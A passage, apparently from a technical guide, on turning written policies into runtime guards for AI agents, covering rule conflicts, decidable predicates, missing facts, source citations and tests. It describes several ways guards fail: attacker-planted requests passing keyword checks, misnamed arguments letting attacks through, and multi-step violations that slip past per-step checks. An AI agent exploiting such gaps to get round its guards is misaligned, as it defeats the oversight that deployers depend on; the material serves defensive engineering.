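2. If a bag exceeds the free allowance and the customer pays for it, the agent may add it.

In symbols, with *extra* for a bag beyond the allowance:

$$\text{extra} \to \lnot\text{allowed} \qquad\qquad (\text{extra} \land \text{pays}) \to \text{allowed}$$

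If a solver finds values that make all the formulas true, the set is satisfiable. If no such values exist, the set is unsatisfiable, so the rules contradict each other. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), which encodes financial law this way, takes a satisfiable result to mean that the provisions contain no internal contradictions.

For if-then rules, this test is too easy to pass. The two baggage rules are satisfiable, because a customer without an extra bag breaks neither of them. The conflict appears only when the solver also has to assume a case in which both conditions hold:

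$$\text{extra} \land \text{pays}$$

Now rule 1 makes *allowed* false and rule 2 makes it true, so no solution exists. The check should therefore run on each pair of rules, with both conditions assumed true. P2T's optional solver check checks for rules with overlapping scopes that would both require and forbid the same thing. With larger sets, a solver can also return an unsat core, a small group of rules that cannot all hold together. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses these cores to show which requirements need repair.

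The conflict in the baggage example comes from an extraction error, but someone has to read the source to discover this. Automatic ways of settling conflicts can go wrong here. Wu and colleagues' system prefers the rule with more or better sources, which makes sense for web pages, but a company policy may state a general rule in several places and its exception only once. When two rules make contradictory demands on a tool, Yu and colleagues remove the tool from both. This avoids blocking the tool completely but leaves it without either check.

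#### Different names for the same thing

A solver treats actions with different names as unrelated, even when the names mean the same thing. If rule 1 forbids `add_bag` and rule 2 permits `book_extra_luggage`, it finds no conflict. Given one rule for economy and another for business class, it may also report a false conflict, for a reservation in both cabins, unless another rule says that a reservation can have only one cabin. ShieldAgent calls such background facts physical rules. One states that private data counts as "red data" under GitLab's classification, so that a rule about red data applies to a case described as private.

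Comparing the rules' text with a language model does not reliably find the conflicts that a solver misses. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) tested this with rules for code-writing models. The researchers wrote a deliberate opposite for each rule in a small collection and asked two models which existing rules it contradicted. One model found nine of the eleven conflicts and the other found five. The researchers also tested a naturally occurring conflict between a rule on preserving data types and a rule on invalid input, which share no vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both missed it in all five attempts. One conflict is too few to estimate a failure rate, but it is the kind that a solver misses and that a search restricted to shared tags would probably skip.

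Merging predicates before looking for conflicts helps, and so does having a person check the list of predicate names, which is much shorter than the list of rule pairs.

Some conflicts involve the order of actions. For example, one rule may allow the agent to look up a reservation only after authenticating the customer, while another allows authentication only after the lookup. The two rules don't contradict each other in any single state, but together they block both tools forever. Yu and colleagues found that their checks accept a pair of rules that deadlocks this way. Finding such loops requires a separate check of the order in which tools must run.

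### When a merge is safe

Two rules are safe to merge if each implies the other, so that no case can satisfy one and break the other. A solver can test this by searching for a counterexample in both directions:

$$r_1 \land \lnot r_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_2 \land \lnot r_1$$

If neither search finds a case, the rules are equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* uses the same two-way test to detect ambiguous requirements. It has a model formalise each requirement five times and flags the requirement if the versions are not equivalent. The solver then supplies a case where the versions give different results, such as a temperature of 40°C. For "at most 24 hours" and "less than 24 hours", it would return a booking exactly 24 hours old, and the airline could decide how to treat that customer.

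The two-way test would have kept the AI Act rules separate if the formulas had used different predicates for testing the alternatives and for recording the reasons. If the model had already merged those predicates, the solver would have reported the rules as equivalent. A reviewer can run the same test without a solver by trying to describe someone who complies with one rule and breaks the other.

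If one rule implies the other but not the reverse, or if nobody is sure, it is better to keep both and link them. In a system where every guard must pass, an extra copy adds a little computing and reading time, while a bad merge can remove a check. Each merged record should keep every source passage and the original wording of each rule so that a reviewer can undo the merge.

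## Keeping only the rules that can be decided from available information

A guard can enforce a rule only if it can determine whether the rule's conditions hold. "The agent may cancel if the customer is too ill to travel" is clear, but an airline's database does not record who is ill. Before anyone writes code for a rule, the pipeline has to check where the facts needed to apply it would come from.

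### A data source for every predicate

A rule is decidable from context if every predicate in it can be settled with information available when the rule is checked. To test this, the model or a reviewer names the item that settles each predicate: an argument of the tool call, a message in the conversation, a record that an earlier call returned, or a query to a read-only tool.

The timing of the check matters because many facts become available only later. For example, whether a refund arrived within seven business days is a yes-or-no question, but nobody can answer it before the agent cancels.

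According to Zwerdling and colleagues, ToolGuard's guards can count the passengers in a booking call's arguments, search the chat history for the customer's consent or an earlier tool call, and use read-only tools to check for free seats.

The review stage applies the test and archives the rules that fail, but its description lists only arguments, chat history and previous tool calls, not new queries. A model that followed this description literally would archive the rule about free seats whenever it could not assume an earlier lookup, even though the guard can look up the seats itself. A review prompt should therefore name the read-only tools. Zwerdling and colleagues do not report how many rules the review archived or how often its decisions were correct.

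The released package has a separate feasibility step that, according to its PyPI page, checks that each policy "can be deterministically enforced". This standard is stricter because a deterministic check always gives the same answer to the same input, while a language model reading a conversation may not.

Chen and colleagues' requirement that predicates be observable is looser, because in ShieldAgent a language model helps determine whether they are true when the guard runs. For example, one GitLab predicate is true if retrieved information agrees with its source, which ordinary code could rarely decide. ShieldAgent also has no archive to record what the guard does not enforce. Under its refinement prompt, the model should rewrite, split or rename a faulty predicate, or remove it if it is unnecessary. Removal is risky when the predicate is a condition that nobody can check. If the model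 deletes "the insurance covers the reason" from the cancellation clause, every insured customer can cancel.

### The cancellation clause, predicate by predicate

Applied to the cancellation clause, the test gives these results:

| Predicate | What settles it | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Booked within the last 24 hours | Booking time in the reservation record, and the current time | A program |
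| The airline cancelled the flight | Flight status | A program |
| The cabin is business | Reservation record | A program |
| The customer has insurance | Reservation record | A program |
| The customer has flown part of the trip | Flight dates and status | A program |
| The customer has confirmed | The conversation | A model, or a program with a narrow definition of "yes" |
| The insurance covers the reason | The customer's own statement | A model can judge the stated reason, but nothing available shows whether it is true |

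Even the easy rows can lack a necessary input. Checking the 24-hour condition requires the current time, and the benchmark's policy text sets the date in May 2024. A guard that used the computer's own clock would calculate that every booking was years too old.

#### What a program can decide

When a fact is on record, the guard should use the record and ignore what the customer says about it. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a vendor's demonstration of policy enforcement, includes one customer who claims to have booked that morning, when the booking is 13 days old, and another who lies about having insurance. The reservation record shows that both claims are false.

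Yu and colleagues go further and exclude everything the agent says. Their guard takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent misled by an attacker cannot unlock a payment by stating that the user approved it.

A language model is a poor substitute for a lookup. When Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to recheck 160 tool calls, it four times classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside the 24-hour window.

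#### What a model must judge

Confirmation is harder to check because customers phrase it in many ways. A search for "yes" misses "go ahead" and wrongly matches "yes, but how much would I get back?" The airline policy also requires the agent to list the details of the action before asking. Yu and colleagues left that requirement out of their checker because they thought a program could not check it.

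A crude program can make such a predicate decidable by changing its meaning. In another test, Yu and colleagues' program checked whether the user had requested a change by searching the user's messages for words such as "update" or "pay". It refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" was not on its list. It also let an agent create a calendar event planted by an attacker, because the user had made a different request, for an email.

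*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du et al., 2026) instead trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge calls from the policy text and whatever the guard can see before execution. The model let violating calls through in 8.2% of the test episodes meant to break the policy, and it blocked something in 7.5% of the legitimate ones. But the paper kept only test cases that an executable checker could also decide, so these results are weak evidence of how well the model handles predicates that only a model can judge, which are the main reason to use one.

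#### What nothing available can decide

The last row of the table combines three questions: what reason the customer gave, whether the insurance covers that reason, and whether the customer is really ill. A model can answer the first from the conversation and the second by comparing the stated reason with the covered ones. Neither the reservation record nor the conversation can settle the third, so splitting the predicate leaves only that part undecidable. The hand-written reference rules that Yu and colleagues use to count violations leave out the covered reasons.

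### When the answer is "unknown"

A guard also needs a way to handle missing facts in rules that are normally decidable, because a lookup can fail or a record can be incomplete. The usual solution is a third truth value, "unknown", which combines with the others as follows:

- "True or unknown" is true, because one true alternative is enough.
- "False and unknown" is false, because one false condition is enough to fail.
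- "False or unknown" and "true and unknown" remain unknown.

Archiving only the predicate that can't be decided preserves most of the cancellation clause. Suppose the guard can never find out whether the insurance covers the customer's reason. The other four facts about eligibility give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In 14 of them, the booking is recent, the airline cancelled or the cabin is business, so the customer may cancel for any reason. In one, none of these holds and the customer has no insurance, so the customer may not cancel. The answer is unknown only when the customer has insurance and no other ground for cancelling. Archiving the whole rule would lose the correct answer for the other 15 combinations, so the review should archive a whole rule only when archiving individual predicates isn't enough.

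Ordinary code does not handle "unknown" this way unless the developer plans for it. ToolGuard's guards are written in Python, where the usual value for missing data, `None`, counts as false in a condition. If `covered` is `None` because it is unknown whether the insurance covers the reason, `insured and covered` fails, and an insured customer with no other ground for cancelling is refused. If `flown` is `None` because it is unknown whether the customer has already flown, `not flown` is true and the cancellation can proceed. The effect of missing data therefore depends on how the developer phrased the predicate.

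Yu and colleagues describe the same asymmetry between preconditions and prohibitions. When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call because its predicate must be true first, but a prohibition lets the call through without warning because it blocks only while its predicate is true. Their compiler therefore favours preconditions for confirmation and authorisation. However, it used prohibitions for both the eligibility rule and the rule about flights already flown, and by their description, an agent that never looked up the reservation could get past both. A precondition requiring the agent to look up the reservation first would close this gap, and the hand-written reference rules include one.

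A small mismatch in an argument's name can cause the same failure. Several of Yu and colleagues' rules for office tools read an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument is `recipients`, so the predicate evaluated to false and never blocked an email. On a suite of workplace chat tasks, rules with this kind of defect let 15 of 105 attacks succeed. Switching to a broader predicate stopped all 15, but it also blocked harmless messages to people and channels that the user had not named, so the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

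#### Choosing a default

The easiest way to resolve an "unknown" is to look the fact up. Bouchekir and colleagues do this for the car assistant. If a rule depends on the window positions and the agent has not read them, the program holds back the air-conditioning command and requires the agent to read them first. The required call is always read-only, so it cannot do any damage. The program also marks a stored fact as unknown after an action whose effect it cannot predict, so that it doesn't rely on the old value.

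If no lookup can help, the guard can block the call, allow it or pass the case to a person. Let *q* be the probability that the policy allows the action, *R* the cost of a false refusal, *V* the cost of a violation and *H* the cost of a person's time. The expected costs are

$$\text{block: } qR \qquad\quad \text{allow: } (1-q)V \qquad\quad \text{ask a person: } H$$

As an invented example, suppose 90% of insured customers who say they are ill are telling the truth, a wrong refusal costs the airline $100 in lost business, a wrong refund costs $300, and a few minutes of staff time cost $8. Blocking the refund then costs an average of $90 per case, allowing it costs $30, and asking a staff member costs $8. For a $40 ticket, allowing the refund would cost only $4 on average, so the airline would do better to allow it without asking. The formula assumes that the staff member decides correctly,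 which requires information the guard lacks, such as a doctor's note.

Shang and colleagues give their guard five responses: pass, monitor, verify, modify and block. In their main evaluation, only "block" stops a call, so developers who want to use "verify" for unknown facts have to add code that makes the call wait. Developers should also decide what happens when a check crashes. Bouchekir and colleagues ignore a crashed check so that it cannot block a sound action, but then it cannot block a bad one either.

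### Testable is wider than decidable

Datla and colleagues apply a broader test to laws and standards. In an optional step of P2T, a model decides whether anyone could objectively establish that an organisation passes or fails a rule, and which kinds of evidence would show it. The results vary widely by document:

| Document | Rules after merging | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
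| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 rules |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 rules |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 rules |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 rules |
| Total as published | 427 | 58.8% | 50 rules |

The total again includes the unlisted fifth document. The four listed documents alone come to about 62%.

The model chooses the evidence from a fixed list of eight channels. Datla and colleagues give only short labels for them, but most are easy to interpret:

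- the system's inputs and outputs;
- its logs;
- its configuration;
- the automatic checks that run when developers change the software;
- its data;
- the code repository;
- access permissions;
- attestations, presumably signed statements by somebody responsible.

Most of these channels suit an auditor better than a guard. An auditor can later use a log to show that an agent broke a rule, or a manager's statement to confirm that staff received training, but neither helps a guard decide whether to allow a cancellation that an agent is about to make. Only 50 of the 427 rules, or 12%, are testable from inputs and outputs, the channel closest to the information a guard has. The share that a guard could decide might be higher, since some guards can also read data or configuration, or lower, because an output may show only part of what a rule requires. For example, one of the HIPAA rules that Datla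 and colleagues built into an assistant requires it to disclose payment for marketing, and the assistant's reply shows whether it disclosed a payment but not whether anyone made one.

The testable shares depend on a judgement, and people disagree to some extent about which rules are testable. Human annotators who labelled rules as testable or not reached a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Matching the channels was harder. The average similarity between the model's choice of channels and the annotators' was between 0.24 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the document. The pipeline's channel labels are therefore a weak basis for deciding which rules to send to a guard.

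### What the filter drops

Vague duties are the most obvious rules to exclude. A program has nothing to compute for a rule that the agent must be courteous or must escalate "material" problems. The model can make this worse by rewriting such a rule to look precise. Datla and colleagues found that P2T sometimes blurs the difference between "may", "should" and "shall", which can turn advice into a requirement.

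Rules about failing to act are also excluded, because a wrongly refused cancellation involves no tool call for a guard to check, even if the reservation record contains every fact needed to recognise the mistake. Bouchekir and colleagues address part of this problem by checking each draft reply as well as each tool call. If the draft tells the driver that something is impossible, the program checks whether the agent looked up the information needed to answer the request. An airline could similarly run the eligibility rule whenever the agent is about to refuse a cancellation. But while code can confirm that the agent asked a question and received a "yes", Bouchekir and colleagues found nothing in the conversation or the tool descriptions from which a program could determine whether the agent should have asked.

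#### Limits that only a sequence can break

The most deceptive losses are rules about a whole series of steps. *Compositional Policy Violations* describes four patterns in which every step passes its own check:

| Pattern | Example | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | An agent makes three purchases of $90. Each is below the $100 limit per purchase, but together they exceed the $250 daily limit. | Keep a running total. |
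| Threshold laundering | An insurer's manager must see any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The account shows $210,000 at the check, and a later document adds $75,000. | Repeat the check on the final figures. |
| Authority creep | Three exceptions to the guidelines require escalation. An application has four, but three processing steps each dismiss one. | Trace the count back to the original evidence. |
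| Context collapse | Each summary is faithful to the one before, but the reviewer ends up with one of five important facts. | Return to the original application. |

These examples are constructed, and the paper does not measure how often such violations happen. It argues that making single-step checks more accurate cannot help, because no single step contains the necessary information. That is true of checks limited to the current step, but a guard that can query records can check more. If a read-only tool returns the day's spending, the guard can enforce the daily limit with an ordinary predicate (today's total plus this purchase is at most $250), which the third purchase fails. The conversation alone would not be enough, because the agent may have made the other purchases in different conversations.

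Threshold laundering can also be fixed simply in many cases, by attaching the rule to the tool that issues the quote. By the time that tool runs, the losses have reached $285,000. The other two patterns are harder to fix. If a processing step deletes the exceptions it dismisses, nobody can recount them later. Even if the evidence is kept, deciding whether an exception is "material" takes judgement, and a second language model may repeat the first one's mistake. For context collapse, the paper concedes that going back to the original application costs nearly as much as making the decision without automation.

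### What to do with archived rules

The explanation in the archive should name the missing fact, because the remedy depends on it. Often the best remedy is a new data source. A tool that returns daily spending would make the purchasing limit checkable, and a link to the insurer's claim decisions would settle whether the insurance covers a customer's reason. The new source has to be trustworthy. Yu and colleagues point out that a rule allowing payments to anyone in the transaction history is only as safe as that history, since an attacker might get added to it by first sending the customer a small payment.

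If no such source exists, the organisation can rewrite the policy. The airline could replace "the insurance covers the reason" with "the customer has stated a reason on the insurer's list". A model can judge this from the conversation, or a program can check it if customers choose their reason from a form with fixed options. But the new rule also gives refunds to people who lie about their reason, so the airline has to decide whether to adopt it. If a model makes the same change while "refining" a predicate and doesn't report it, it has changed the policy without the airline's approval.

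A person has to decide the remaining cases, but the guard can first settle every predicate possible and pass on only the unknown ones. For cancellations, staff would see only insured customers who have no other ground for cancelling and have met the remaining conditions, along with each customer's stated reason. Until one of these remedies is in place, an archived rule should stay in the agent's prompt, because the agent may still follow it there.

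### Can the rule operate at all?

A rule can pass the decidability test and still fail as soon as it runs, like the authentication rule that blocked the tools needed for authentication. NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' system, looks for such defects with a program that uses no language model. It relies on two small tables that a person prepares: one lists the tools that can satisfy each predicate's requirement, and the other lists the arguments that each predicate reads. If *T* is the set of tools a rule guards, *E* the tools that can satisfy its requirement, *R* the arguments its predicate reads and *P*ₜ the arguments that tool *t* accepts, the rule keeps only the tools

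$$T' = \{\,t \in T : R = \varnothing \ \text{or}\ R \cap P_t \neq \varnothing\,\} \setminus E$$

If no tools remain, the program rejects the rule. For the retail version of the authentication rule, *E* contains the two tools that find a customer by email or by name and postcode. Removing them from the guarded set ends the deadlock and leaves the requirement in force for the other tools.

The full set of checks found these defects:

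| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applies to every tool, and the program cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| The predicate reads an argument that the tool does not accept | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system can ever satisfy the requirement | 5 | 0 |
| The rule requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |

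The third row includes authentication rules for the airline, which has no authentication tools. A stronger model made the same mistake, and its rule would have blocked every call to the airline's 14 tools.

Yu and colleagues measured the value of the checks by running the rest of the compiler on the same candidates with and without them. Without any checks, it produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five retail rules, three of which could not function. With the checks, it produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could function. The checks take milliseconds, so there is little reason to skip them.

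NOMOS largely avoids undecidable predicates by letting the model choose only from a prepared vocabulary of 34 predicates for three customer-service domains, each with code that evaluates it. However, a clause outside the vocabulary cannot become a rule. The model proposed rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve in retail, and any clause it misses silently goes unenforced. ToolGuard's archive is better in this respect, at least for the rules its model has found.

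None of these checks compares a rule's meaning with the policy. NOMOS's rule that basic economy flights cannot be modified passes all of them and runs without error, but it also blocks customers who only want to change cabin, which the policy allows.

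## Checking that each rule's source is real and supports it

A rule can pass all the earlier checks and still have no basis in the policy. Each record cites a source passage, but the model that wrote the rule also wrote the citation, so both can be wrong. A false citation is probably worse than none, because a reviewer who sees a quotation beside a rule has less reason to open the policy. It can also reach customers, because when Yu and colleagues' guard blocks a call, it returns the policy sentence cited for the rule to the agent, which may give that sentence to the customer as the reason for a refusal.

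### How references go wrong

Here are five errors, with invented examples based on the cancellation clause:

| Error | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation is not in the document | The confirmation rule quotes "Customers must confirm every cancellation in writing." | A text search |
| The quotation is real but belongs to another rule | The confirmation rule quotes the four grounds for cancelling, which do not mention confirmation. | A comparison of the rule with the passage |
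| The quotation stops too early | The insurance rule quotes the words about having insurance and omits the rest of the sentence, which requires the insurance to cover the reason. | A program can notice that the quotation ends in mid-sentence |
| The section number is invented | The eligibility rule cites "Section 4.2", but the airline policy has headings without numbers. | A lookup in the list of headings |
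| The tool or data field does not exist | The rule guards `cancel_flight`, but the tool's name is `cancel_reservation`. Or it reads a `reason` argument, which the tool does not take. | A comparison with the schema, the list of tools and data fields |

Wrong tool and field names are errors about the software rather than the policy, but they arise in a similar way, when the model fills in a name that sounds right.

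People also misquote policies. Zwerdling and colleagues present the cancellation clause as a verbatim quotation from the benchmark, including the words "explicit customer confirmation should be obtained prior to canceling a flight", but the benchmark's policy has no such sentence. The requirement itself comes from the policy's general rule about changes to the booking database. An exact search would not find the quotation, and somebody would then have to find the real source.

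### A checking procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks of the text before the question that needs judgement:

1. Normalise the quotation and the document, so that differences in spacing, line breaks, hyphens and quotation marks do not matter. Leave every word and number as it is.
2. Search the document for the exact quotation.
3. Store the position of the match: the version of the document, the heading, and the first and last character.
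4. If there is no exact match, find the closest passage and hold the rule for review.
5. Extend the passage to include neighbouring words that change its meaning.
6. Ask separately whether the extended passage supports the rule.
7. Compare every tool, argument and data field in the rule with the schema.

On its own, a program can normalise and search the text, store positions and check names. It can also suggest near matches and extend a passage to the end of its sentence. But a person or a model has to decide whether a near match is the right passage, whether an exception elsewhere applies, and whether the passage supports the rule.

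Storing the position prevents some errors. If the model returns only a quotation, the program can fill in the heading from the place where it found the text, so the model cannot invent a section number. When the organisation publishes a new version of the policy, the program can also list the rules whose passages have changed.

#### Near matches

TAG, the system in *Beyond Similarity*, has a fully automatic test for quotations, which the paper calls faithfulness. The program accepts a quotation that occurs in the document character for character. Otherwise it slides a window along the document, 50 characters at a time, and compares the quotation with the text in each window. The similarity score is

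$$\text{score} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total length of the two texts. The program keeps the rule if the best score is above 0.85 and discards it otherwise.

The window is 50 characters longer than the quotation, which makes the test much stricter for short quotations. If the quotation has *n* characters, the highest possible score is

$$\frac{2n}{n + (n + 50)} = \frac{n}{n + 25}$$

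This exceeds 0.85 only when *n* is at least 142. An 80-character quotation with one wrong letter scores at most 0.75, so the program discards the rule. Each of the four grounds for cancelling is shorter than 142 characters. But a 300-character quotation can score 0.92 and pass even if the model has dropped the word "not" and reversed its meaning.

A near match should go to a reviewer with the differences marked, especially changes to negations, numbers and words such as "only". If the reviewer accepts the match, the record should store the document's wording instead of the model's.

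#### Neighbouring qualifiers

TAG first prompts the model for the shortest passage that preserves the complete meaning. This keeps references readable but depends on the model correctly identifying where the meaning is complete. A second prompt instructs the model to keep each exception with the rule it qualifies.

A program can catch some quotations that leave out needed context by looking for signal words. If a quotation begins with "otherwise", the program adds the sentence before it. In the newer airline wording, "otherwise" begins the list of grounds for cancelling, and the sentence before it is the one about flights already flown. If the quotation is an item in a list, the program adds the line that introduces the list.

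Some qualifiers are too far away for this. The cancellation clause mentions reasons that the insurance covers but doesn't list them. The policy gives those reasons, health and weather, in its section on booking, so the eligibility record needs a second reference.

### Does the passage support the rule?

In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate policies into Datalog, a language for logical rules. Their system, first called PCAS, is now FORGE, and the revised paper is titled *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Yu and colleagues credit the system with "coverage and entailment checks". The revised paper calls the entailment check "faithfulness" and uses it to test whether the cited requirements justify each rule. This is much harder to determine than whether a quotation is in the document, which is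 all that TAG's faithfulness test checks.

A passage entails a rule if the rule must be true whenever the passage is. Checking for entailment catches rules that go beyond their source. For example, the airline policy does not entail that every insured customer may cancel, because the insurance does not cover every reason for cancelling.

Entailment doesn't catch rules that leave out part of a requirement. In the notation used for splitting,

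$$C \to (A \land B) \quad\text{entails}\quad C \to A$$

The policy requires that the customer confirm the cancellation and not have flown any part of the trip. It therefore entails a rule that requires only confirmation, and that rule passes the check. If the set contains no other rule, the guard lets customers cancel trips they have partly flown. Finding this omission requires the reverse check, which tests whether the rules cover everything the passage requires.

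An example from Palumbo and colleagues suggests a simple way to check a rule for both omissions and additions. The policy forbids an agent from sending a message to an outside recipient if the message contains sensitive data and untrusted input has influenced it. The Datalog rule has three predicates: the action sends something outside, untrusted input has influenced it, and it contains a secret. A reviewer can match each condition in the passage with a predicate, and anything left unmatched is either a condition the rule omits or a predicate the model added.

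The reviewer also has to read how the program defines each predicate, because the name can mislead. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline rules, every tool that changes a reservation requires `UserConfirmed`. They explain that any confirmation in the user's earlier messages satisfies this predicate, whichever reservation it concerned. But the policy requires the agent to list the details of the action and get a "yes" to that action. Suppose a customer agrees to pay for an extra bag and then asks what would happen if she cancelled. If the agent immediately tries to cancel, her earlier "yes" satisfies the confirmation rule. Yu and colleagues' guard is stricter. Every change it lets through uses up the confirmation, so even a retry after a failed attempt needs a new "yes".

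If a model judges whether the source supports a rule, it should do so in a separate request that contains the rule, its predicate definitions and the extended passage. The prompt must let the model answer that the passage does not support the rule.

Palumbo and colleagues point out that a failed check can also reveal an ambiguity in the policy. In either case, somebody has to revise the rule before the system enforces it. The paper gives no error rates for the two checks, so it doesn't show how many bad rules such checks miss.

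### Why ToolGuard handles references twice

ToolGuard prompts the model for references in the first step, when it drafts the rules. Zwerdling and colleagues say that references ground each rule in the document and reduce hallucinations. Having to quote a source makes it harder for the model to supply a rule it learned from another airline's policy.

The later correction step is necessary because splitting and merging change the rules. When the model splits the cancellation requirements into eligibility, confirmation and flights already flown, all three rules may inherit the same quotation, even though it supports only one of them. A merge can leave a rule with one reference when it needs two. Zwerdling and colleagues do not state these reasons, but placing the correction step late is consistent with them.

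Because the review comes before the correction step, it may pass a rule that has no real source. If a model is then told to correct the bad reference of an invented rule, it may choose the passage that fits best, making the rule look better supported than before. The prompt should therefore let the model return the answer that no passage supports the rule, and any such rule should go to a reviewer.

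Some wrong references remain. ToolGuard's precision scores, reported earlier as between 0.82 and 0.88, mean that 12–18% of the cited passages were not ones that the human annotators had listed for the tool in question, though they may still be real sentences. *AI Agents Policy Adherence* lists the correction as an optional step in the released package, so a developer who switches it off to save time has to check the references another way.

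### From each passage back to the rules

The reverse check starts with the document and asks which rules cover each passage. For the cancellation requirements, the result could look like this:

| Passage | Rule that cites it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The four grounds for cancelling | Eligibility | Covered, if the rule contains all four |
| The agent must transfer the case if the customer has flown part of the trip | No flights flown | Partly covered: the guard blocks the cancellation but cannot make the agent transfer the case |
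| The customer must confirm changes to the booking | Confirmation | Covered |
| Refunds arrive within 5 to 7 business days | None | No rule needed |

A passage without a rule may be harmless, like the promise about refunds, but the record should give the reason.

TAG sends a passage back for another attempt if no rule cites at least half of its text. This check can miss gaps inside a passage. For example, if one rule says that business-class customers may cancel but cites the whole list of grounds for cancelling, the overlap is 100% even though the other three grounds have no rule. If the second attempt also fails, TAG logs the passage and drops it, so somebody has to read the log to find out which passages have no rule in the finished set.

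Smaller units make these gaps easier to see. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses smaller units in Automated Reasoning checks, a service that translates a document into logical rules and tests whether a language model's answers agree with them. The service has the same extraction problem as a guard, although it checks answers rather than tool calls. AWS announced the new source references on 23 February in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026).

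AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a service that marks a document with line numbers and breaks it into numbered "atomic statements", each a single fact. A "fidelity report" then links every rule to the statements that support it, explains the link, and gives the rule an accuracy score between 0 and 1 with a reason. It also scores the whole policy on how much of the document the rules cover and how closely they match it. Reviewers see a table of statements with the rules that depend on each, so they can work from the document without reading formal logic.

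The report covers variables as well as rules, which is useful because a variable's description can also contain policy. For example, if the description of `covered` says that the insurance covers illness and bad weather, that list needs a source too.

According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyGenerateFidelityReportContent*, the service can update the report to match edited rules. This helps because an edited rule may no longer fit its old reference, a problem that ToolGuard's second pass also addresses.

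AWS's documentation does not explain how the service calculates its scores, so someone still needs to read a rule with an accuracy score of 0.9. In AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyRuleReport*, the field for supporting statements is optional. A developer should therefore run a quick automated search for rules where it is empty, since these may have no source.

### How often references fail

Published measurements mostly cover the parts a program can check. Invented tool names seem to be rare, at least when the model has the list of tools. Yu and colleagues rejected none of their 132 airline and retail candidates for naming only unknown tools. The mismatched arguments described earlier were more common.

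For TAG, *Beyond Similarity* reports a faithfulness above 0.94 on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. It also tested leaving out the verification phase, which includes both the faithfulness and the coverage check:

| Document | Rules with verification | Rules without | Score with verification | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's neutrality policy | 119 | 127 | 68.2% | 64.5% |
| NBA labour agreement | 195 | 205 | 35.9% | 30.2% |

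One score is the share of biased sentences repaired, which differed by four sentences out of 107. The other is the share of questions about player transactions answered correctly, which differed by nine questions out of 156. The paper suggests that unsupported rules displace useful ones, and that more of them can arise from the longer NBA document. This explanation fits the results, but the test removed both checks together, so it does not show how much each one contributed.

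#### SAGE's evidence and hallucination rates

The largest measurement is in *SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), which extracted 3,896 rules from 115 company guideline documents for people who label data. It reports an evidence rate of 84.8% and a hallucination rate of 3.2%, or about 125 rules.

Both rates depend on embeddings. For each rule, a program finds the most similar sentence in the source document and sorts the rule by that similarity:

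| Highest similarity | Label | Share of rules | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 or more | Evidence | 84.8% | 3,304 |
| From 0.40 to below 0.65 | Ambiguous | 12.0% | 467 |
| Below 0.40 | Hallucination | 3.2% | 125 |

The rates therefore measure resemblance, which is weaker than support. A rule that lets every insured customer cancel would probably count as having evidence, because it closely resembles the airline's sentence about insurance. The method can also miss the evidence for a correct rule that combines several sentences, because the rule may not closely resemble any one of them.

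Sedigin and colleagues had no answer key. They chose the thresholds using the same documents they report results on. An expert inspected the output for 10–15 of those documents and found the scores consistent with human judgement. A separate model scores each rule for clarity, completeness and three kinds of fit, but none of these criteria directly measures whether the source supports the rule.

The hallucination rate was 15.7% when the same model made a single pass without checks. Sedigin and colleagues credit the improvement to their pipeline's checks. This is hard to confirm from their breakdown, because the scoring stage removed no rules and the next stage removed only 117 duplicates. Retries or the two-stage extraction may explain some of the difference.

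An earlier test in the same work also suggests that the fall in hallucinations overstates the gain in supported rules. Before any checks, the model's output had an evidence rate of 77.8% and a hallucination rate of 20.2%, and the other 2% was ambiguous, meaning the program cannot determine whether a rule has a source. In the finished set, the hallucination rate was 17 points lower, but the evidence rate was only 7 points higher because the ambiguous share rose by 10 points.

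## Testing the rules and measuring their effect

A guard can block the wrong customers even when the rule behind it cites the right passage. Developers therefore test the guard on cases with known answers, then compare how an agent behaves with and without it.

### From examples to tests

In ToolGuard, a model turns each example in a rule's record into a software test. A test consists of a tool call, the facts the guard will look up, and the correct verdict. The test runs without the airline's database, so the model also writes the lookup tools' replies. In an example from Zwerdling and colleagues, three passengers try to book economy on a flight with two economy seats left. The simulated lookup returns two seats, and the guard should block the booking.

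The examples for the cancellation clause include an economy customer who booked 18 hours ago and another who booked 36 hours ago without insurance. With the benchmark's clock at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, the two tests could look like this:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Booking time in the simulated reply | 9 p.m., 14 May | 3 a.m., 14 May |
| Cabin | Economy | Economy |
| Insurance | None | None |
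| Flight status | Operating | Operating |
| Correct verdict | Allow | Block |

The two tests differ only in booking time, so a guard that gets both right must be using it. The flight status also matters, although neither example mentions it. If the simulated reply in test 2 showed that the airline had cancelled the flight, "block" would be the wrong verdict.

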